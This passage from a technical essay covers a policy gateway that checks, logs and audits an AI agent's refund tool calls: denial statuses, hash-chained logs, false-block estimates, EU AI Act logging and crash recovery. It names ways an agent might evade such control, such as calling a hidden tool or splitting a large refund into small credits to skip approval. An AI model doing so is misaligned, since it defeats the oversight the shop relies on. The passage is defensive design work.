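| Tool and arguments | In `input` | Tool name; arguments only if the operator opts in |
| Facts used | In `input` | No field |
| Policy version | Revision of the policy bundle | No field |
| Rule | In `result`, or as a list of rule IDs | No field |
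| Verdict and reason | In `result` | No field, though `error.type` can hold an error code |
| Approver | No field | No field |
| Effect on the target | No field | The tool's own result, only if the operator opts in |

OPA's list of rule IDs includes every labelled rule that evaluated successfully, including helper rules, so it may not show which rule decided the outcome. The refund policy avoids this by returning the deciding rule's name with its verdict.

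The `input` document may contain personal data. Before OPA sends an entry, it evaluates a masking policy that can erase or replace fields. If the shop's gateway also sent the customer's email address and a free-text reason, this policy would remove the first and overwrite the second:

```rego
package system.log

mask contains "/input/customer_email"

mask contains {
    "op": "upsert",
    "path": "/input/reason",
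    "value": "**REDACTED**"
} if {
    input.input.reason
}
```

The double `input` is correct because the masking policy receives the whole log entry as its input, and the original query is a field inside it. OPA lists the affected paths under `erased` and `masked`, so a reader can tell a removed field from one that was never there. Masking applies only to the query's input, the result and the stored return values of functions such as HTTP requests. OPA can also log HTTP headers that the operator selects, but the policy can't mask them, so the operator shouldn't select one that carries a token. The gateway's own log needs separate masking.

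OPA's log can also have gaps. Operators can write rules that drop entries, and they can cap the number of decisions logged per second, so that OPA discards any entries above the cap. An agent stuck in a loop could exceed that cap when the records matter most. OPA also logs nothing while it is down, even though the gateway is refusing calls. The gateway should therefore keep the main record and use OPA's log to supplement it.

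### What OpenTelemetry leaves out

OpenTelemetry's conventions are mainly useful for finding slow or failing operations. They leave out tool arguments and results by default because these can be sensitive. A denied call may not produce an `execute_tool` span, since no tool ran. If the harness creates one anyway, the conventions allow it to set `error.type` to a custom value such as `policy_denied`.

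TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions also have no attribute for a human approval and nothing that ties an approval to the action it authorized. The article notes that every attribute in the generative-AI group still has the status "Development", so names may change. A team that builds on the conventions should therefore record which version it uses. The conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.

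Microsoft fills part of the gap in its own OpenTelemetry library, which can add a span for a security check. Microsoft recommends placing this span under the span of the operation the check protects, and adding one for each check if several run in a row. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists optional fields for the policy's ID, name, version and decision, but requires a risk category and a severity. These requirements suit a filter for harmful content better than a refund limit, for which the shop would have to invent a category.

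### Denials, timeouts and calls that never happened

A dashboard might count every call that didn't succeed as "blocked". That would combine events that need different responses:

| Event | What reached the tool | Suggested status |
|---|---|---|
| A rule refused the call | Nothing from the gateway | `denied` |
| The policy engine didn't answer | Nothing from the gateway | `check_failed` |
| The gateway sent the call and got a timeout | Possibly the call | `unconfirmed` |
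| Nobody answered an approval request in time | Nothing from the gateway | `approval_expired` |
| The gateway ran a preview and nothing further | Only the preview | `previewed` |
| The gateway hid the tool from the list | No call existed | None |

The timeout is the most dangerous outcome to mislabel because the policy allowed that refund and the payment service may have paid it. An employee who reads "blocked" and refunds the customer by hand could pay twice. An expired approval doesn't show whether the refund was justified, but frequent expirations suggest that the shop has too few reviewers. A preview needs its own status because it reached the service and could have had side effects there.

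When the gateway hides issue_refund, it can log that the tool was hidden, but not whether the agent would have used it. A model may still call a hidden tool that appeared earlier in the conversation, and the gateway logs that attempt as an ordinary denial.

By contrast, the proxy in Microsoft's *Supplemental*, a guide to policies for MCP, intercepts only `tools/call` messages, so the agent sees the full list of tools and its attempted calls appear in the audit log. Requests to read a resource or fetch a prompt pass through the proxy unchanged, so the log can't show whether the agent read a sensitive document that way.

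### What to tell the agent

After a denial the agent still has to answer the customer. For the $500 refund, the gateway could return this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Denied: $500 exceeds the $480 still refundable on charge ch_1042. The gateway did not send this refund. Do not try to pay it another way. You may propose a smaller refund, which may need a person's approval. Reference: rec_2051"
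      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The message reports that the gateway did not send the refund, which the gateway can verify itself. Stating that "no money has been paid" would require evidence from the payment service. An employee can use the reference to find the record if the customer calls.

The instruction not to try another way is modelled on Agentao, which gives the model a similar instruction after every denied or cancelled call. Agentao returns a message in these cases partly because some model APIs require a result for every tool call. Jin and colleagues expect the instruction to reduce attempts to get around the policy, but they did not test this quantitatively. The instruction is only a prompt, so the gateway still has to check whatever the agent proposes next.

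How much of the reason to tell the agent depends on the rule that blocked the call. The remaining balance is harmless to reveal, and the agent needs it to suggest a sensible amount. But if the shop refuses a refund because it suspects fraud, the agent might repeat that reason to the customer. The shop could then tell the agent only that staff must handle the request, and keep the full reason in the record.

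MuleSoft's gateway signals a denial differently. When a call targets a blocked tool, MuleSoft returns HTTP status 200 with an error in the body:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "error": {
    "code": -32008,
    "message": "Access denied to: issue_refund"
  }
}
```

Returning status 200 for a blocked call is defensible, because the HTTP exchange worked. But monitoring software that counts only HTTP errors will miss the denials, so the operator has to count error code -32008. The denial is a protocol error, so the client might not pass it on to the model, and the message names the tool without explaining why the call was blocked. Client software should treat a denial as final, unlike a dropped connection, because repeating the call will normally get the same answer.

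### Hash chains and signatures

Somebody who can edit the log could remove an embarrassing denial or invent one. A hash chain makes many such edits detectable. The gateway stores a hash with each record, computed from the record and the previous hash:

```
h(i) = H( h(i−1), record(i) )
```

If someone changes the amount in record 5 from $500 to $50, the record no longer matches h(5). Recomputing h(5) breaks the match at record 6, so they would also have to recompute h(6) and every later value to the end of the log.

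A person with full access could also recompute all the later hashes. One common defence is for the gateway to regularly send the latest hash to a separate system, where the people who manage the log can't change it. Another is to sign each hash with a private key, so that no one without the key can produce a valid replacement.

| Tampering | Chain alone | Chain with signed hashes | Chain with latest hash stored elsewhere |
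|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one old record | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Editing it and recomputing the later hashes | Missed | Detected, unless the attacker has the key | Detected |
| Deleting the newest records | Missed | Missed | Detected for records up to the last stored hash |
| Never writing the record | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Writing a false record | Missed | Missed | Missed |

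The last two rows describe the important limits. A signature shows that the holder of the key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the billing system's balance was correct, that the gateway logged every call, or that the blocked call had no effect. A compromised gateway can sign a false denial and forward the refund anyway. The hashes would still be valid, but comparing the log with the payment service's refunds would reveal the false denial.

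Tamper evidence also conflicts with deleting personal data, because removing a customer's name from an old record breaks the chain. The gateway can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate store and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chained record. Deleting the stored data, and the key if it is specific to that customer, leaves the chain intact.

### Estimating false blocks from the records

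Reviewers can also use the records to estimate how often the policy blocks calls it should have allowed. They need to judge a random sample of denials against the shop's written policy, using the recorded facts and the conversation. Customer complaints reveal only some of these errors, because many customers give up without complaining.

Each rule needs its own sample, because accuracy can differ as much between rules as it did between the hand-written airline gates. In this invented month, the shop has 4,000 denials from two rules, and reviewers judge 50 from each. The second rule, `wrong_customer`, refuses refunds on charges that belong to somebody else:

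| Rule | Denials | Sampled | Judged wrong | Estimated false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `over_balance` | 3,600 | 50 | 1 (2%) | 72 |
| `wrong_customer` | 400 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 160 |
| Both | 4,000 | 100 | 21 | 232 (5.8%) |

Weighting each rule by its number of denials gives (3,600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.40) / 4,000 = 5.8%. Dividing 21 by 100 gives 21%, which is far too high because the sample contains as many denials from the rare rule as from the common one.

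The estimates are still rough. The 95% confidence interval for `wrong_customer` is about 28% to 54%, and even the low end justifies fixing the rule. Perhaps the rule fails for customers who ordered without logging in. The interval for `over_balance` is about 0.4% to 10.5%, or 13 to 380 false blocks, so the reviewers should draw a larger sample from that rule next month.

The 5.8% is the share of denials that were wrong. Anthropic reported a different figure for its auto mode classifier, the share of legitimate calls that were blocked. To calculate that share, the shop also needs to know how many legitimate calls the gateway allowed. With 96,000 allowed, the policy blocked 232 of 96,232 legitimate calls, or 0.24%. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could report whichever looks better. An example in Open Policy Agent's documentation drops log entries for allowed requests, and a shop that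 copies it to save space should at least keep a count of those requests.

Retries can distort either figure. If an agent proposes the same justified refund five times and is blocked each time, that adds five false blocks, though only one customer was affected. Reviewers can use the `retry_of` links to count the series once.

Reviewers should also separate mistakes in the software from mistakes in the policy. If the software misapplied a sound policy, for example because the billing system counted a cancelled refund as paid, the software needs a repair. If the policy itself is too strict, its owner needs to decide what to do about it. The shop can test a changed rule by applying it to old denials, provided masking hasn't removed a field the rule needs. None of these estimates include calls the agent never proposed because the tool was hidden or the agent's prompt discouraged using it.

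### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring once the system is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

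The Act doesn't mention blocked tool calls, policy versions or hash chains. It prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. A denied call is still plausibly an event that helps identify a risk. The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, so a record of who approved what would be useful evidence, even though OpenTelemetry has no field for it.

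The high-risk provisions now start later than August 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues gave in March 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

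The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. An agent that helps a bank decide on loans to individuals probably is high-risk, and its logs would have to meet the requirements starting in December 2027.

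## In what order should the steps run, and what if the gateway crashes midway?

A gateway that combines the mechanisms described so far would take the $120 refund through nine steps:

1. It normalises the call, converting $120 to 12,000 cents and adding the verified caller and the charge's balance.
2. It evaluates the policy, which returns "escalate". A denial would end the process here.
3. It requests a preview, which gives the refund's expected effects and the charge's current version, 7.
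4. It evaluates the policy again, with the previewed effects as additional facts.
5. It obtains the clerk's approval for this call on this version of the charge.
6. It writes down its intent to send the refund, together with the idempotency key.
7. It sends the refund with the key, on condition that the charge is still at version 7.
8. It reads back the result by looking for the refund in the payment service's list.
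9. It records the outcome and then answers the agent.

This sequence combines parts of several designs, which their developers tested separately if at all.

### How the steps depend on each other

The first policy check comes before the preview because a preview reaches the payment service, uses the gateway's credentials and may have side effects. The gateway should stop a $500 refund before that point. The second check comes after the preview and covers effects that don't appear in the arguments. For example, a $60 refund is below the automatic limit, but the preview may show that it would also cancel the rest of the order.

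The two checks answer different questions. The first decides whether the gateway may preview the call, and the second decides whether it may execute it. If the preview fails, the list of effects is missing, and as with a missing balance, the policy shouldn't let the refund through. The rule for automatic refunds therefore requires an empty list:

```rego
auto_refund if {
    input.stage == "execute"
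    valid
    input.amount_cents <= remaining
    input.amount_cents <= data.limits.auto_refund_cents
    count(input.preview.other_effects) == 0
}
```

The preview may be hours old when the clerk answers, so the gateway repeats steps 2 to 4 after the approval and asks the clerk again if the effects have changed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that similarly rechecks permissions and the target's state immediately before each call.

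The gateway should mark the approval as used and store the intent in a single database transaction, as Agent libOS does. If it marked the approval first and crashed before storing the intent, the clerk would have to approve the refund again, although nothing had been sent. If it stored the intent first, a crash could leave an intent ready to send and an approval that another call could still use.

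The gateway has to log the outcome before the agent sees it. Otherwise the agent could tell the customer that the money is on its way, and a crash could then erase the gateway's evidence for that statement.

### Why the intent comes first

No database transaction can cover both the refund and the gateway's record of it. If the gateway kept the key only in memory and wrote its record after sending the refund, a crash in between could leave it with no record of the refund. The agent might then propose the refund again, and if the gateway sent it with a new key, the shop would pay twice.

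The record that links a damage claim to its key can also hold the intent, as long as it shows how far the call has got:

```json
{
  "claim_id": "claim_5520",
  "state": "prepared",
  "request": {
    "charge_id": "ch_1042",
    "amount_cents": 12000,
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "if_charge_version": 7,
  "idempotency_key": "5b0c2f8e-6d1a-4c1e-9a57-2f1f7f3c9d10",
  "approval_id": "apr_88",
  "approval_expires": "2026-10-07T14:20:00Z"
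}
```

The gateway changes the state to "sending" just before it sends the request, and to "refunded", "refused" or "unconfirmed" afterwards. If the gateway stores an intent before sending each call, a missing intent means this gateway never sent the call. A stored intent doesn't prove that the call was sent, since the gateway may have crashed before sending it.

The log entry also has to survive the crash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) follows the same rule of logging a call with side effects before its tool starts. In its tests, an entry counted as written once it was handed to the operating system, without being forced to the storage device. Such an entry survives a program crash but could still be lost in a power cut. A gateway that moves money should wait until the entry is on disk before starting the tool, preferably in a database on another machine.

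### Three crashes

| When the gateway crashes | State in the log | At the payment service | What the restarted gateway should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | "prepared" | No refund | Check the policy and the approval again, then send with the stored key |
| After sending | "sending" | The refund may still be under way | Look for the refund, and if it is absent, resend with the same key while the key and the approval are valid |
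| After the refund, before the record | "sending" | $120 refunded | Find the refund and record it, without sending anything |

The second and third crashes leave identical logs, so the restarted gateway has to query the payment service to tell them apart. A crash just after the gateway writes "sending" but before the request leaves also produces the same log. Even a simple harness can have this problem. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a call that never started still appears after a crash as "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which the paper lists as an open problem.

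If the refund isn't in the list, it may still execute later, as Li's proof about delayed requests showed. Resending with the same key prevents a second payment, but the resent request may be the first one to execute, so it needs valid permission. If the clerk's approval lasts ten minutes and the gateway is down for an hour, the gateway should request the clerk's approval again and keep the old key, because the original request could still arrive.

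If the clerk now refuses, the gateway may be unable to stop the original request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check permission when they accept a request from those that check it when the effect happens. With the first kind, withdrawing permission after acceptance doesn't stop the request. The gateway can then only keep checking for the refund and tell the clerk if it appears.

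The version condition can also cause an error after the gateway restarts. If the first request succeeded, the charge is now at version 8. When the gateway resends the refund on condition that the charge is at version 7, a service that checks the version before the idempotency key will report a conflict. The gateway might then treat the refund as failed and show the clerk a new preview for another $120. After a resend, it should treat a conflict as an unclear outcome and search for the refund by its claim number.

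If there is no key, or the key has expired, the gateway shouldn't resend the refund automatically. If the refund isn't in the list, the gateway should mark it as unconfirmed and hand it to a person.

### What the existing systems do after a crash

Agent libOS is more cautious than this procedure. If the runtime can establish that it never sent a call, it abandons the intent and releases the approval. If sending may have begun, it never repeats the call automatically. It can query the service for a receipt if the developer has installed a function to do so. Otherwise the outcome remains unknown, and the task waits for a person.

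Zhang tested this by crashing worker processes at six points while an independent ledger counted the calls that reached the service. Each test allowed at most one call and required unclear cases to be left for a person. All six tests passed. In a separate test that included a restart, an agent in a simulated customer portal had to issue one partial refund with a key and read back the order. It succeeded in all three runs, which is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

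*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway that gives each approved action a single-use allowance. The gateway checks the request against the approval, claims the allowance in a shared database, obtains the target's credentials, checks permission again and sends the call. If the response is lost, the allowance stays used, so the gateway may look for the result but may not send the call again. This suits services without idempotency keys, but some refunds won't go out until a person steps in.

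In He and Yu's tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances produced exactly one success per allowance. When 32 calls went through the gateway at the same time, only one took effect. The target was a mock service, and the shared database ran on a single computer. They did not test recovery from a gateway crash.

A second copy of the gateway can cause trouble even without a crash. If copy A freezes for a minute, copy B may treat it as crashed and take over its intents. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests a lease, a right to write to the log that expires unless the holder renews it. The lease stops A from writing to the log after it resumes, but A may still send the refund if it passed its last check just before freezing. Both copies take the key from the same intent record, so the payment service pays the refund only once.

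### Should a model handle the recovery?

In an experiment from *LogAct* (2026), a new agent took over from one that had crashed while calculating checksums for a large set of folders. It read the crashed agent's logged intentions, found 1,184 finished lines in the output file and continued with the remaining 816 folders. The file showed which folders were finished, and calculating a checksum twice would have done no harm. While a refund request may still be under way, the agent can't tell from a similar record whether the refund will go through, and sending the request again could refund the customer twice.

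Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on simulated tasks with timeouts and partly finished work. When the models received only the evidence, they reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 cases. When they also received a next action recommended by a planning program, they did so in 30. Ordinary software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions.

In a separate test without language models, the planner completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did three simpler methods, so a gateway can probably use fixed rules for recovery. But the programs in these tests had a full list of how each service might behave, including possible delays, and a shop wouldn't have such a list for its payment company.

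### Permission to compensate

A compensation can do as much damage as the action it offsets. Suppose the gateway skipped review for any refund the agent described as compensation for a failed order. The agent could pick an old $480 charge, report that the order had failed, and refund all of it despite the $100 limit. The gateway therefore has to check who may compensate, for which action and up to what amount.

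*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds this permission into the original rule. Its "reasoning plane" decides whether an agent may act, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision with a company's existing security tools. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from the agent's plan to the audit record. The fifth, where the call leaves the system, is the last point where the call can be blocked without a compensating action.

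A rule that permits an action under some condition also implicitly permits the compensation if the condition later becomes false. For example, a rule that lets the agent charge $60 for a lamp if it is in stock also permits the refund if the stock count turns out to be wrong. In Agent libOS, by contrast, a compensation would be a new operation with its own permission, checks and audit record, but Zhang has not built this feature.

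| Situation | Permission included in the original rule | Separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| A $470 order fails at night | The refund can go out at once | The refund waits for a clerk, because it exceeds $100 |
| A clerk has already refunded the order by hand | The refund may go out twice unless the gateway checks the balance | The new check can catch the earlier refund |
| The agent has lost its permissions since the charge | The refund may still be possible | The refund needs somebody else's permission |
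| The order fails for a reason the rule doesn't mention | The permission may not apply | The policy decides as usual |

Tallam's design also has a conflict when the compensation is a refund. In an example with a tool also called `issue_refund`, an agent could avoid the approval required for a large refund by granting several small credits. Tallam would therefore require approval for anything that pays out value, whichever tool the agent uses. This would include a refund for a failed order, even though that refund is already approved under the other rule. Taken literally, the requirement would also mean that a person must approve every $20 refund.

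A shop could combine the two designs. When the gateway permits the $60 charge, it could also store an expiring permission for one refund of that charge, up to $60. The refund would still go through the nine steps, with its own key and a balance check, but it wouldn't need a clerk.

The gateway should also find out what happened to the original call before compensating for it. If the $60 charge timed out and the gateway tried to refund it immediately, the payment service might reject the refund because no charge existed yet, then execute the charge a minute later. Zhu and colleagues also forbid compensating for a step while another step that depends on it exists or is still pending. In the shop, this rule would prevent a refund while an order to ship the lamp might still go through. Otherwise, the customer could end up with both the lamp and the money.

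### How long the steps take

Evaluating rules takes almost no time. With 32 rules, Tallam measured an average of about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, and less than 20 microseconds in 99% of cases. However, only the core of the policy engine exists. The program simulated the agent and the four other planes, so these times don't include billing lookups or issuing credentials, which Tallam estimates at tens of milliseconds.

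The other steps have fewer published timings. Zhang built a working runtime but makes no claim about its speed. CAPER's check of a shell command took a median of 3.2 seconds. For the $120 refund, these delays are trivial compared with the wait for the clerk. For a $60 refund without review, the preview, the disk write and the read-back probably cause most of the delay, and a shop would have to time them with its own payment service.

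### Leaving steps out

A call that only reads a charge needs four of the nine steps: normalising, one policy check, execution and a record. Repeating the call does no harm, so it needs no intent, key or read-back. It still needs the policy check because reading can reveal confidential data, and a highly sensitive read may also need approval. If later rules depend on what the agent has read, the gateway must record the read before returning the data. Otherwise a crash could leave no record that the agent has seen a confidential document, and the policy might then let the agent email a stranger.

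For calls that change something, the tool may make some steps impossible:

| What the tool lacks | What the gateway can't do | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A preview | Steps 3 and 4 | Decide from the arguments and current facts, and send more calls to a person |
| An idempotency key | Resend safely after a crash | Look for the effect, and hand unclear cases to a person |
| A way to look up effects | Step 8 | Rely on the tool's response, and mark the call as unconfirmed if none arrives |
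| An undo | Compensate for a mistake | Delay the call or have a person review it first |

An old text-message service might lack all four. If the gateway crashes after sending a message, it must risk either a duplicate or a missing message. It can safely resend a notice that an order is ready for collection, since a second copy does little harm. If a payment tool has the same gaps, a person should decide, since they can phone the recipient before paying again.
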